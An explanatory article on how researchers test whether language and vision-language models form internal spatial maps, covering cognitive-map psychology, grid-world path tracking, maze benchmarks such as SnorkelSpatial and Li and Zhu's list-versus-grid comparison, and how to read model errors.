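# Testing whether language and vision models build internal maps: grid-world navigation and spatial-memory games

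## What an internal map is and how a game can test for one

An internal map, or cognitive map, is a stored representation of where things lie relative to one another. A person, an animal or a machine can use it to answer new questions and follow routes it has never taken. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about which animals have one. Researchers now ask the same about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text, and about vision-language models, which also take in images. They test the models in small artificial worlds, mostly mazes, landmark walks and hunts for hidden objects, and check whether the moves and answers fit a layout or only repeat a sequence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the question contested and cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who holds that models of the usual kind lack such a representation in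 principle.

### Tolman's rats

The American psychologist Edward Tolman made the idea famous in a 1948 article, "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". The article drew on an experiment he had published two years earlier with Ritchie and Kalish. Fifty-six rats learned to cross a platform and follow a long raised runway, with several right-angled turns, to a box of food. After five full runs, the experimenters blocked the runway and opened 18 straight paths that fanned out from the platform, a layout called the sunburst maze. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took the one that led almost directly to where the food had been. The scoring covered 12 of the paths, so the chance baseline, the score from choosing at random, was about 8%. A rat that had stored only a chain of turns would have no reason to favour a path it had never walked. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned where the food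 was.

The result has not replicated well. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 13 published studies with 47 experiments, including the original, and found shortcutting above chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32%, the animals or people favoured the paths next to the blocked one, and in 26% they had no preference. Simpler strategies could also lead a rat to the shortcut. In the 1946 experiment, a lamp stood behind the food, so a rat could have walked towards the light. Rats in later studies seldom did so, but Tolman's design had no control to exclude it. A rat could also have used its own movements to keep track of the direction of the food, and stored nothing else about the room.

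Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality for 60 people. The group without a lamp did not pick the corridor that led to the goal, while people who saw a lamp above the goal were more likely to head that way. People who missed the shortcut could still draw a fairly accurate plan of the maze. Whether someone takes the shortcut is therefore weak evidence, either for or against a map. Duvelle and Grieves object to treating this maze as proof of cognitive maps, but they do not reject cognitive maps in general, for which there is other evidence, including brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats the textbook version, which omits the failed replications.

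### Routes, layouts and points of view

Route knowledge means knowing a sequence of landmarks and turns, such as "left at the church, then second right". Survey knowledge means knowing the overall layout, including the direction from the church to a shop that one has only reached by a roundabout way. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) describe a third form between these two, a network of places and connecting paths, perhaps with rough distances but without a common set of coordinates. People explored a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes, then had to walk from one object to another along the corridors. On successful trials, 63% of the routes were new to the walker, rising to 90% when a barrier forced a detour, which remembered routes cannot explain. But in an earlier test in the same maze, where people had to walk straight towards an unseen object, half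 of them performed near chance and the average error was around 70 degrees. A network accounts for both results because it supports new detours through known junctions but gives only a rough idea of straight-line direction.

This matters for interpreting tests of models, because finding a "new route" through a maze may require only a network of connected places. Poor aim on shortcuts doesn't settle whether someone has a map, either. In *Metric information in cognitive maps*, Baumann and Mallot (2023) reanalysed data from a virtual maze with invisible "wormholes" that moved walkers from one part to another without their noticing. They compared a network labelled with distances and angles with a flat map distorted to fit those labels as closely as possible. The two predicted people's shortcuts equally well, so someone with a distorted map can behave like someone with no map in the strict sense.

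Descriptions of space also differ in their point of view. An egocentric description starts from the observer's own position and heading ("the door is on my left"). An allocentric one uses a fixed frame, as a printed map does ("the door is north of the stove"). People who are walking see their surroundings egocentrically and have to convert what they see into an allocentric description. One way to do this is path integration, which means working out your current position by adding up your moves and turns. Errors accumulate with distance. Ding, Chan and Saunders (2026) point out in *Does viewing a top-down map facilitate spatial learning from navigation* that people's judgements of direction can be off by 40 to 85 degrees even in places they know very well, so it would be unreasonable to require perfect accuracy from a model before concluding that it has a map.

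A world model is a representation of an environment's state and of how actions change it, and an internal map is the spatial case. The idea goes back to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it. Recent papers define "world model" in different ways. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires only that a network's internal activity represent the current state in some nontrivial way, and leaves the effects of actions aside. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the term to an entire text generator that predicts what an agent will observe next, given the history and the agent's latest action. Under that definition, a program can be a world model even if no one can find a representation of the world inside it.

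### Why researchers use grids

A grid world is an environment made of square cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. The program that runs it tracks the exact location of the agent, every wall and every object, so it can score each move and answer without human judgement and compute the shortest route for comparison. Researchers can make the task harder by enlarging the grid.

The program can also generate a new random layout for every trial. Even a 4×4 grid has 24 borders between neighbouring cells, each with or without a wall, which gives 2²⁴ or about 17 million patterns. A 7×7 grid has 84 borders and roughly 2×10²⁵ patterns. This variety addresses an objection that Li and colleagues illustrate with tic-tac-toe. A programmer could predict every next board perfectly with a table of move sequences, but nobody would want to say that the table models the game. For all but the smallest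 random grids, such a table would be impossibly large. However, a new layout rules out little besides recall of the answer, because a model may still have picked up general habits for solving mazes from its training text.

In a small example, an agent moves on a grid with columns numbered 1 to 4 from west to east and rows numbered 1 to 4 from south to north. The agent starts in the south-west corner, cell (1,1), and moves east, east, north, north, west. It passes a fountain after the first move and an oak after the fourth.

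```
row 4   .  .  .  .
row 3   .  E  O  .
row 2   .  .  x  .
row 1   S  F  x  .
col     1  2  3  4
```

S marks the start, F the fountain, O the oak, E the end, and x the other cells on the route.

Anyone who remembers the list of moves can use this route knowledge to answer some questions without picturing the grid. For example, the fountain came before the oak, and the moves from the fountain to the oak were east, north, north. To return to the start, the agent reverses the order and the directions of its moves: east, south, south, west, west.

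Now ask where the fountain lies from the agent's final cell. No entry in the list contains the answer. One has to write each move as a change in column and row and add:

(1,1) + (1,0) + (1,0) + (0,1) + (0,1) + (−1,0) = (2,3)

Stopping the same sum after one move gives the fountain's position, (2,1). Subtracting the agent's position from the fountain's gives (0,−2), so the fountain is two cells due south of the agent. The agent took four moves to get from the fountain to its final cell. It could return in two through (2,2), a cell it has never entered, which makes this route a small version of Tolman's shortcut.

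"South" is the allocentric answer. If the agent faces the way it last moved, which was west, the egocentric answer is "on the left". Games that use egocentric moves, such as "forward" and "turn left", are harder because one mistaken turn rotates every step that follows.

A model can also do the sum from the list when the question is asked, without having stored anything map-like beforehand. There is some evidence that language models work partly this way. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 families short texts about kinship (such as who is whose daughter), rankings and similar relationships. The models that could do the task mainly stored the stated links in pairs and combined them when a question required it, rather than placing everything in one coordinate system in advance. Because of the subject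 matter of the texts, the finding applies to places only by analogy. Stored links between places would still meet the definition of an internal map given above if a model could combine them to answer new questions, but they would be simpler than a chart with coordinates.

### What the agent has not seen

The shortcut through (2,2) carries a risk, because a wall may stand in the way. Partial observability is the condition in which each observation shows only part of the environment, so that the agent must remember or infer the rest. What the agent takes the layout to be under this condition, including what it is unsure of, is its spatial belief. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, treat it as a probability, which in words is:

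P(layout | observations and actions so far)

The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability of each possible layout given everything the agent has seen and done.

Suppose the game hides a key in one of the 16 cells, each equally likely, and the agent sees only the cell it occupies. Before it looks, every cell has a probability of 1/16. By the end of the five moves it has seen six cells and found no key, so each of the other ten has a probability of 1/10. If it then steps south into (2,2) and finds that cell empty too, each of the remaining nine has a probability of 1/9. The belief must be conditioned on the actions as well as the observations, because the cell that "no key here" eliminates depends on the agent's position. An agent that has lost count of its moves will eliminate the wrong cells, and its belief will be wrong even though every observation was correct.

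### Behaviour that a map should make possible

Shortcuts are the traditional sign of an internal map. A model that has seen the five-move walk should be able to go from the end to the fountain in two moves, and from the fountain to the oak by another route if something blocks the first. A network of known connections is enough for many detours, so it is more telling to ask the model for a direction or a path across cells the agent has not visited.

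A map should also stay the same when the place is presented differently. The walk above could be given to a model as a list of moves, a table of coordinates or a drawing, and the fountain would be south of the end in each. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, make this comparison in their benchmark, SPACE, which shows the same places as first-person images, overhead images or arrays of characters. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, found that a Gemini model's accuracy on small mazes was two to five times higher when the maze was given as a list of connected cells than as a visual grid. They take this as evidence against a robust map. The result does show that the model's performance depends on format, but a model that misreads the drawing will fail even if it could have mapped the layout correctly. The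 comparison is therefore most informative when the tester has checked that the model can read both versions.

Linked questions offer a subtler test. If the fountain is two cells south of the end and the oak is one cell east of the end, then the oak must be one cell east and two north of the fountain. A model that drops one of the two northward moves would put the end at (2,2) and the oak at (3,2). It would then say that the fountain is one cell south of the end and that the oak is one cell east and one north of the fountain. Both north-south distances are wrong, but they agree with each other. Consistent errors like these are better evidence of a single underlying layout than a few correct answers that the model may have reached separately. Li and Zhu, by contrast, report that their models appeared to treat each question on its own and did not build on what earlier questions had established.

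Finally, a model has to update its map when the world changes. If the agent comes back and finds that the fountain has moved to (4,1), every answer that involves the fountain should change, and the relation between the oak and the start should stay the same. A model that keeps giving the old position has a record of the place but isn't updating it. One that changes unrelated answers too probably never had a stable layout.

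### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text, or text and images, and produces more text. To run a game, a controlling program stores the grid and describes the agent's first view. The model replies with a move. The program carries out the move, adds the reply and a description of the new view to the history, and passes the whole history back as input for the next turn. By turn 20, that input contains 20 views and 19 moves. In practice, the software saves intermediate results for the earlier text to avoid reprocessing it, but the model still draws on the full history each turn.

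A rat in a maze must remember what it saw, whereas a model can reread the record of what it saw, as long as that record fits within the amount of text the model can accept. A game that tests a rat's memory may therefore test instead whether a model can find the relevant lines in a long record and combine them. Designers who want to test retention in a model have to shorten the record or withhold parts of it.

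The model may also write notes to itself. Many current models reason step by step in text before answering, and a line such as "I am now at (2,3), fountain at (2,1)" is a small written map. If the history keeps that line, the model can use it to choose its next move. Some set-ups delete the reasoning after each turn, so the model has to work out its position again each time from the record of views and moves. Two experiments with the same maze and the same model can therefore measure rather different abilities if only one of them keeps the reasoning.

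## Tracking position through a written list of moves

A model that writes "I am now at (2,3)" after each move is doing path integration in writing. The simplest tests check only this skill. The model reads a start state and a complete list of moves and turns, then states where something is or which way it faces. The model doesn't choose any moves, and the text contains all the information it needs.

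### The update rule

Three numbers describe an agent on a grid: its column x, its row y and its heading θ. If headings are angles counted counterclockwise from east, then east is 0°, north 90°, west 180° and south 270°. A turn changes only the heading, and a one-cell step changes only the position:

turn by φ: θ → θ + φ (less 360° if the total reaches 360°)

step: (x, y) → (x + cos(θ + δ), y + sin(θ + δ))

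Here δ is the direction of the step relative to the heading: 0° for forward, 90° for left, 180° for backward and 270° for right. When every heading is a multiple of 90°, the sines and cosines are 0, 1 or −1, so each step changes one coordinate by 1 or −1.

The tester has to define "right". In the egocentric tasks in *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026), "right" means "turn right, then walk", so an agent at (0,0) facing north that follows "right 2, forward 1" ends at (3,0). If "right" means a sidestep that leaves the heading unchanged, the same agent ends at (2,1).

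*SnorkelSpatial*, a benchmark from the AI data company Snorkel AI, uses sidesteps. A few particles sit on a square board, and the board can also move and turn, carrying the particles with it. The published sample uses a 5×5 board centred on (2.5, 2.5). Turning the board by 180° adds 180° to every particle's heading and, if the board turns about its centre, sends a particle at (x, y) to (5 − x, 5 − y). The four actions then give the following results.

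| Action | Particle P1 | Particle P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.5, 2.5), facing south | (4.5, 2.5), facing east |
| Rotate P2 by 90° | (1.5, 2.5), south | (4.5, 2.5), north |
| Move P1 backward by 1 | (1.5, 3.5), south | (4.5, 2.5), north |
| Rotate P2 by 0° | (1.5, 3.5), south | (4.5, 2.5), north |
| Rotate the board by 180° | (3.5, 1.5), north | (0.5, 2.5), south |

The question is which way P1 faces, and the answer is north. A model that failed to account for the board carrying its particles would output south. Only the last action affects the answer, because two of the others concern P2 and the remaining one moves P1 without turning it. An orientation question requires only adding up the relevant turns. A location question is harder because the direction of each step depends on all the turns before it.

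### Why long lists are hard

If a model makes each update correctly with probability p and never corrects an error, the probability that n updates are all correct is pⁿ. At 99% per update, a model completes 10 updates without error 90% of the time, 50 updates 61%, 100 updates 37% and 200 updates 13%. At 99.9%, it completes 200 updates without error about 82% of the time. A small improvement in reliability per step can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

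The formula is a simplification, because actions irrelevant to the question can't make the answer wrong, two wrong turns may cancel out, and a model that checks its work can correct a mistake.

### From near-guessing to 99%

The full SnorkelSpatial problems use a 20×20 board with three particles and lists of 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 actions. A particle that moves off one edge reappears on the opposite side. There are 330 problems, all in text. Some questions are absolute (allocentric) and concern a particle's coordinates, tile number or compass direction. Others are relative (egocentric) and concern the location or orientation of one object as seen from another.

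When Snorkel AI launched the SnorkelSpatial benchmark in October 2025 (*Introducing SnorkelSpatial*), only a handful of models got more than half the answers right. On the leaderboard, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning scored 85%, o3 77%, GPT-5 74%, gpt-oss-120b 53% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15%. GPT-5.4, a later entry, scored 99%, and Snorkel has since archived the benchmark.

If the problems divide evenly among the five lengths and every action matters, then by the compounding formula GPT-5's 74% corresponds to about one mistake in 220 updates, and GPT-5.4's 99% to about one in 7,600. Many actions don't affect the answer, so both figures overstate how reliably the models handle the actions that do.

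In the October 2025 results, the top five models became less accurate as the lists of moves got longer, as the formula predicts. Relative questions were harder than absolute ones, which is also expected, because the model must track two objects correctly instead of one. If it tracks each correctly 80% of the time, independently, it gets both right only 64% of the time. The top models did worst on tile numbers, which they have to work out from the position as an extra step.

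The lowest-scoring 19 of the 33 models on the leaderboard scored between 11.8% and 15.5%. Snorkel gives no chance baseline, but the question types allow an estimate. A random guess is right 25% of the time among four directions and 0.25% of the time among 400 tiles. Guessing therefore scores about 10% if the five question types (absolute location, tile, absolute orientation, relative location, relative orientation) are equally common, and about 12.6% if orientation questions make up half the set. These models may have done little more than guess compass directions, perhaps with a few short problems solved properly.

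Some low scores may not reflect poor tracking, though. Some of the rankings are odd, with o4-mini scoring 15% while the older o3-mini scored 38%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro finishing behind the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Snorkel counts a problem as wrong if ten attempts produce no answer in the required format, and the leaderboard does not separate these failures from wrong positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 15% is therefore poor evidence of how well it can track position.

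### Two tests from 2023

The earlier tests required something closer to a map. In *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models*, Yamada, Bao and colleagues (2023) described a walk that had an object at every stop and ended at a place already visited, and the model had to name the object there. For example, if someone starts at an apple, goes up to a banana, right to an orange, down to a grape, and then left, the answer is the apple. The model has to know which object lies at which position and recognise the apple's cell, although the text never gives the apple's position relative to the grape.

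Yamada and colleagues used square, triangular and hexagonal grids as well as rings. On walks of eight steps, a random choice among the objects would be right 12.5% of the time. Eighteen people answered a sample of the same questions.

| Layout | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 69% | 90% |
| Ring | 22% | 78% |
| Triangular grid | 20% | 58% |
| Hexagonal grid | 5% | 41% |

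GPT-4 fell below chance on hexagons because it often named the first object in the walk. Squares may have been easier because tables, city blocks and maze-programming exercises are common in training text, though people found squares easiest too. Across 6,100 of GPT-4's answers, each additional step lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 29%, while the number of connections in the layout made no detectable difference.

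The mistakes are more informative than the scores. On square grids, GPT-4's wrong answers tended to be one cell away from the right one, but neighbouring cells are often next to each other in the text as well. To separate distance on the grid from distance in the text, Yamada and colleagues listed a whole 3×3 grid row by row, so that an object directly below another came three places later in the list. GPT-4's errors peaked at three and six places from the right answer, which are one and two rows away in the same column. A model that treated the grid as a plain list would not be expected to produce that pattern, so GPT-4 had captured some of the two-dimensional arrangement even when it answered wrongly.

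GPT-4's accuracy depended on how the text described the map. With the whole map given in advance, it scored 57% when the text went row by row and 44% when the text wound back and forth through the grid. Adding coordinates to the winding version raised the score to 53%. The researchers also tested family trees, with questions such as "What is the cousin of the moped?". GPT-4 did worse on trees than on squares but better than on rings, whereas GPT-3.5 did better on trees than on squares.

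The other test, from the same year, is in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, by Microsoft researchers Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues. It turns experiments on human planning into text. In one prompt, room 1 leads through room 3 to a chest with 10 dollars in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to a chest with 50 dollars in room 6. The connections then change so that room 3 opens onto room 6 and room 4 onto room 5. The model's task is to pick the better room to enter from the lobby. The correct answer is now room 1, so a model that relies only on room 2 having been the better choice will get it wrong.

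The team built such tasks on six networks, with rooms, people or objects as the items, and gave them to eight models. The model also has to plan, so it can fail because of poor search as well as a poor map. GPT-4's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.99 for goals one step away, 0.82 for two steps and 0.55 for three. It did worst on networks with densely connected clusters. Models could list the links correctly when asked for them one by one, but they proposed routes that went in loops or used doors that did not exist. Over 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans contained an invented link. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models showed little or no capacity for cognitive maps, and that the successes came from routes already spelled out in the prompt.

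That conclusion fits the models of 2023 but is too strong for language models in general. Part of the failure came from how the models had to answer. Prompting them to reason step by step raised GPT-4's score on one kind of shortcut from 0.56 to 1.00 and GPT-3.5's from 0.52 to 1.00, but it did not help GPT-4 with shortcuts through a teleporter. Qin and colleagues found in 2026 that open models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer unstated relationships even between invented names, though each text contained only two links, far fewer than a CogEval network.

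### What written working changed

Yamada and colleagues told their models to answer "without any explanation", so a model had to work through eight moves internally before producing the first word of its answer. A model that can write notes can start each update from the last position and heading it wrote down. SnorkelSpatial's leaderboard is consistent with writing having a large effect. GPT-5 scored 74%, while gpt-5-chat, a version that answers without a long reasoning phase, scored 15%. They are different models, though, so other differences between them may account for part of the gap.

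Written working also shows where a model goes wrong. Sidhu and Hockenmaier gave each model a worked example and asked for the final coordinates after a series of egocentric moves. GPT-4o was right on 71% of the two-dimensional walks. In one longer sequence, it was facing west and wrote that a clockwise quarter-turn would leave it facing east instead of north. East is to the right on a printed map, so the model had switched from the agent's frame of reference to the map's fixed one. GPT-4o made more of these errors on longer walks.

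Gemini 3 Pro, tested in the same study in March 2026, got every two- and three-dimensional walk right. It also handled arbitrarily long sequences, fractional step lengths and turns that were not right angles. The skill does not require a very large model. An eight-billion-parameter version of Llama improved from 33% to 82% on the two-dimensional walks, ahead of GPT-4o, after training on 3,000 examples with the reasoning written out. These results are what one would expect if tracking position is a short procedure that a model can learn and repeat.

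Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* describes a newer test, released in 2026, with 80 questions on three-dimensional geometry, the arrangement of objects in a scene, and vector operations for games and augmented reality. GPT-5.5 led with 93.8%, but this score is not comparable to SnorkelSpatial's 99% because none of the test's seven categories involves following an object through a long list of moves. The errors are still relevant to tracking position. All 16 models failed to compute a signed turning angle and to give the vector for a step to the left, usually because they reversed a sign or confused left and right. Some answers also lost marks for omitting a required operation or the final answer line. More reasoning did not help in Snap's comparisons, probably because the problems are short and a model that starts with the wrong convention for left and right will keep using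 it however long it reasons.

### One answer or the whole grid

Each SnorkelSpatial problem ends with a question about a single fact. But in *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, October 2026), the model reads a starting grid of about 250 cells and a list of events, and has to return the final value of every cell. An event may reflect a region, fill in a border, or move pieces until they hit an obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than GPT-5.4, returned a perfect grid 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64.

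After 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the roughly 4% it would have scored if its one-event success rate had compounded (0.95⁶⁴). Its wrong answers were often partly right. After 64 events it had 82% of the cells right on average, against 51% for copying out the starting grid. Xu and colleagues used different rules from Snorkel's, and one of their events can change many cells at once, so the two scores do not measure the same skill at different lengths. But they do show how much a near-perfect score depends on the model having little to track. In SnorkelSpatial, twelve numbers describe the entire changing state: two coordinates and a heading for the board and for each of three particles.

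GPT-5.4's 99% score is good evidence that a model can reliably update such a state over as many as 200 actions when the text gives every action and the model can write out its working. Whether the written coordinates count as a map is a separate question. The score is little evidence about whether a model can build a layout from partial views, because SnorkelSpatial gives all the starting positions in one coordinate system. The model never has to work out how two partial views fit together, as an agent must when it explores a maze whose walls it cannot see in advance.

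## Solving a maze when the whole layout is given

When a maze test shows every wall, the model reads the complete layout, the start and the goal, then writes out a route. The input already serves as the map, so the test measures how well the model reads a layout and searches it.

### Making a maze and writing it down

A common type of test maze begins as a grid with a wall on every border between cells. A program picks a cell, moves to a random unvisited neighbour, and removes the wall between the two. When its current cell has no unvisited neighbours, it backs up to the most recent cell that has one and continues from there. This method, called depth-first search, follows one branch as far as it goes before trying another.

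In a 3×3 grid with cells numbered (column, row) from the south-west corner, one run might go (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,2), (3,1), (2,1) and get stuck. The program then backs up to (3,2) and goes on to (3,3), (2,3) and (1,3). It has made eight openings, the fewest that can join nine cells, and exactly one route connects any two cells. Also removing the wall between (1,1) and (2,1) would create a loop.

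The tester can give the model this maze as a list of connected cells:

```
(1,1)-(1,2)   (1,2)-(2,2)   (2,2)-(3,2)
(3,2)-(3,1)   (3,1)-(2,1)   (3,2)-(3,3)
(3,3)-(2,3)   (2,3)-(1,3)   (1,1)-(2,1)
```

The same maze as a character grid, with # for wall, a dot for open floor, S for the start and E for the end, looks like this:

```
# # # # # # #
# . . . . E #
# # # # # . #
# . . . . . #
# . # # # . #
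# S . . . . #
# # # # # # #
```

The walls need their own characters, so a maze of n×n cells takes (2n+1)×(2n+1) characters. Some tests use a simpler design in which each wall fills a whole cell.

Both versions hold the same information, but finding a cell's exits takes different steps in each. To find the exits from (2,2) in the list, one looks for the entries that contain (2,2), which lead to (1,2) and (3,2). In the grid, one finds the fourth character of the fourth line, then checks the characters on either side of it and the fourth character of the lines above and below. A language model receives the grid as one long string of text, so it has to count accurately across lines to check above and below.

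### Breadth-first search

A program can find a shortest route through any maze whose whole layout is given by using breadth-first search. The search starts from one cell, notes every cell one move away, then every new cell two moves away, and so on. For each new cell, it records the cell from which it was reached.

| Moves from start | New cells | Reached from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) | |
| 1 | (1,2) and (2,1) | (1,1) |
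| 2 | (2,2) | (1,2) |
| 2 | (3,1) | (2,1) |
| 3 | (3,2) | (2,2), and also (3,1) |
| 4 | (3,3), the goal | (3,2) |

Reading the last column backwards from the goal gives the route (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,2), (3,3). The program handles all the cells at one distance before starting on the next, so the first route it finds to any cell is always a shortest one. In this maze it can reach (3,2) in three moves from either side of the loop, so there are two shortest routes to the goal. A program that records only one previous cell for each cell will return only one of them.

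The search never uses direction or straight-line distance, and it would work just as well if random words replaced the coordinates. Solving a maze from a list therefore requires only a network of connections, not survey knowledge.

### Lists against grids

In April 2026 Li and Zhu published a comparison of the two formats. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat on 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. After the depth-first search, their generator opened each remaining interior wall with a probability of 0.2, which adds about three openings to a 5×5 maze and about 13 to a 9×9 maze.

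One prompt asked only for the route, as a series of coordinates. A second told the model to reason step by step before answering, and a third told it to give the route and then explain it. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference route exactly. The table gives the results for the first two prompts when they included no worked examples.

| Model and prompt | 5×5 list | 5×5 grid | 9×9 list | 9×9 grid |
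|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, route only | 8% | 34% | 2% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step by step | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini, route only | 32% | 32% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini, step by step | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, route only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, step by step | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat, route only | 14% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
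| DeepSeek-Chat, step by step | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |

With step-by-step reasoning, three of the four models did much better when given the maze as a list than as a grid. Without it, Gemini did better with grids. GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference between the two formats under either prompt. Worked examples did not reliably help. DeepSeek-Chat's step-by-step score on 7×7 lists fell from 40% with no examples to 28% with three and 20% with five.

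Li and Zhu treat the gap between formats as evidence against a robust map and attribute it to habits tied to a particular format. They add that their evidence is behavioural, so a model might encode the layout internally but fail to use it. Three of the four models they tested are the small, cheap versions in their families, which limits how far the conclusion generalizes.

When the prompt asked for the route first and the explanation afterwards, Gemini's score on 5×5 lists rose from 8% to 78%, and Claude's from 0% to 74%. This is puzzling, because an explanation written after an answer can't improve it. Perhaps the models worked out the route before answering, or perhaps the bare prompt caused failures that had little to do with mazes, such as answers in the wrong form. Claude's scores on lists make the second possibility plausible. With the bare prompt, it scored 0% at every size except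 6×6, where it scored 28%, and it got the same 28% with three and with five worked examples. Li and Zhu's own explanation is that the models tended to head straight for the goal and ignore the walls.

The grid scores are oddly uniform. Each model, with its best prompt, solved between 30% and 38% of the 5×5 grids and between 10% and 14% of the 9×9 grids. Gemini scored 34% with or without step-by-step reasoning. All four models may have the same difficulty reading grids, or something in the test may have capped their scores.

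Exact matching is one possible explanation. In the 3×3 maze above, a model that went east from the start would find a shortest route, but a scorer that had stored the other one would mark it wrong. Li and Zhu added loops on purpose, so such ties must have occurred. However, the same rule applied to both lists and grids, and Gemini still reached 86% from lists. Exact matching can explain the gap between formats only if the format affected which of two tied routes a model chose.

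Other tests suggest that strong models can read character grids well. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) reports results from March and April 2026 on *MazeBench*, a set of 110 mazes. The scorer accepts any of up to 50 stored shortest routes. On 100 mazes, most of them between 5×5 and 13×13, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80% from character grids and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90%. They solved only 2% and 31% from pictures of the same mazes at the same low reasoning setting. Both models are stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5, so the better grid scores could come from the models, the scoring or both. Still, the gap between the grid and picture scores shows that a model can fail badly on one presentation of a maze and still have the skill to solve it.

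In *Navigating Mazes with Large Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, van Noesel found that many of these failures come from misreading the maze. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite attempted mazes in 11 formats. The mazes had no loops, so each had only one correct route, and models were scored on the share of that route they completed before their first error. Both models scored highest with lists of connections in a structured data format and lowest with images and drawings made of text characters. On the two larger maze sizes, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the wrong start cell in 78% of the image trials and 55% of the text-drawing trials. The grid lines in the images were only one pixel wide, which may have made them unnecessarily hard to read.

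Van Noesel also varied the form of the answer. Both models did best when listing coordinates and worst when giving egocentric instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored close to zero on egocentric answers, which may reflect the left-right mistakes described in the previous section.

### Asking about the same maze twice

Li and Zhu also tested whether models build on what they have already worked out. In a single prompt, they gave the maze as a list and asked four true-or-false questions, the last of which repeated the first. For example, they asked whether (4,3) is closer to (0,3) than to (1,3) along the corridors.

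| Model | 5×5, first time | 5×5, repeated | 9×9, first time | 9×9, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 98% | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 50% | 84% | 48% | 70% |

Gemini and GPT-5-mini worked out the repeated answer from scratch, and Gemini wrote out a full breadth-first search each time. The website of SpatialBench, the public platform for these tests, lists "No spatial memory" as a key finding. But recomputing an answer is weak evidence that a model has no map. A model with a map of the corridors would still have to trace a route to find its length, and it might well trace the same route twice.

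Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the behavior the test was designed to detect. It often referred to its "previous analysis" or pointed out that the question was a repeat. Its accuracy was identical both times at all five maze sizes, as one would expect if it carried its answer over, but averaged about 50%, the same as guessing. The models that recomputed were right nearly every time on the small mazes.

DeepSeek-Chat's results better support Li and Zhu's view. Its accuracy on the same question about the same 5×5 mazes rose from 50% to 84%, so it must have given contradictory answers for at least 17 of the 50 mazes. This is hard to explain if the model uses a single stored layout each time.

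To measure reuse, Li and Zhu asked another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rate how much of the reasoning for the first question reappeared in the reply to the last. A high rating can mean that a model reused its earlier reasoning or that it worked through the same steps again. Gemini, which started again each time, scored 90 to 97 out of 100, higher than Claude, which referred back to its earlier work and scored 85 to 88.

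A related task used the corners of the maze, A (top left), B (top right), C (bottom left) and D (bottom right), and its centre, M. It asked whether A is closer to M than to B, whether D is closer to M than to C, and whether B is closer to C than to M. Li and Zhu expected the earlier answers to help with the last one. However, the last question requires the distances BC and BM, and neither of the others supplies them. At most they set limits:

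BM ≤ AB + AM

Depending on the model, accuracy on the last question ranged from 2.4 percentage points below the average of the other two to 2.6 points above it. With 250 mazes per model, differences of that size can easily arise by chance, so the task provides little evidence about whether the models combine information.

GPT-5-mini's scores on this task fell from at least 96% on every question on 5×5 mazes to 4% on 9×9 mazes. Guessing would give 50%, so missing or unreadable answers are a more likely cause than bad reasoning. Its 9×9 replies to different questions were also almost identical in wording, which would fit a blank or standard reply each time.

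The sample maze that Li and Zhu print with these questions also has a fault. It lists 23 connections for 25 cells, one fewer than the minimum needed to join them all. The maze is split into two parts, with the start in one and the goal in the other, and (4,3) has no route to either of the cells in the question quoted above. This may be a copying error in the appendix, since they say they guaranteed a route from start to goal. But if the models received the list as printed, the question had no right answer.

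### Searching in words

Van Noesel studied how Gemini 2.5 Pro solves mazes by searching its reasoning for words that suggest a method. Terms such as "queue" and "visited" suggested a graph-search procedure, such as breadth-first search, while "right-hand" and "southeast" suggested a rule of thumb, such as following one wall or heading towards the goal. Gemini scored higher on formats that prompted more procedure words, and lower on those that prompted more rules of thumb or more unsupported claims of success, such as "easy, right?"

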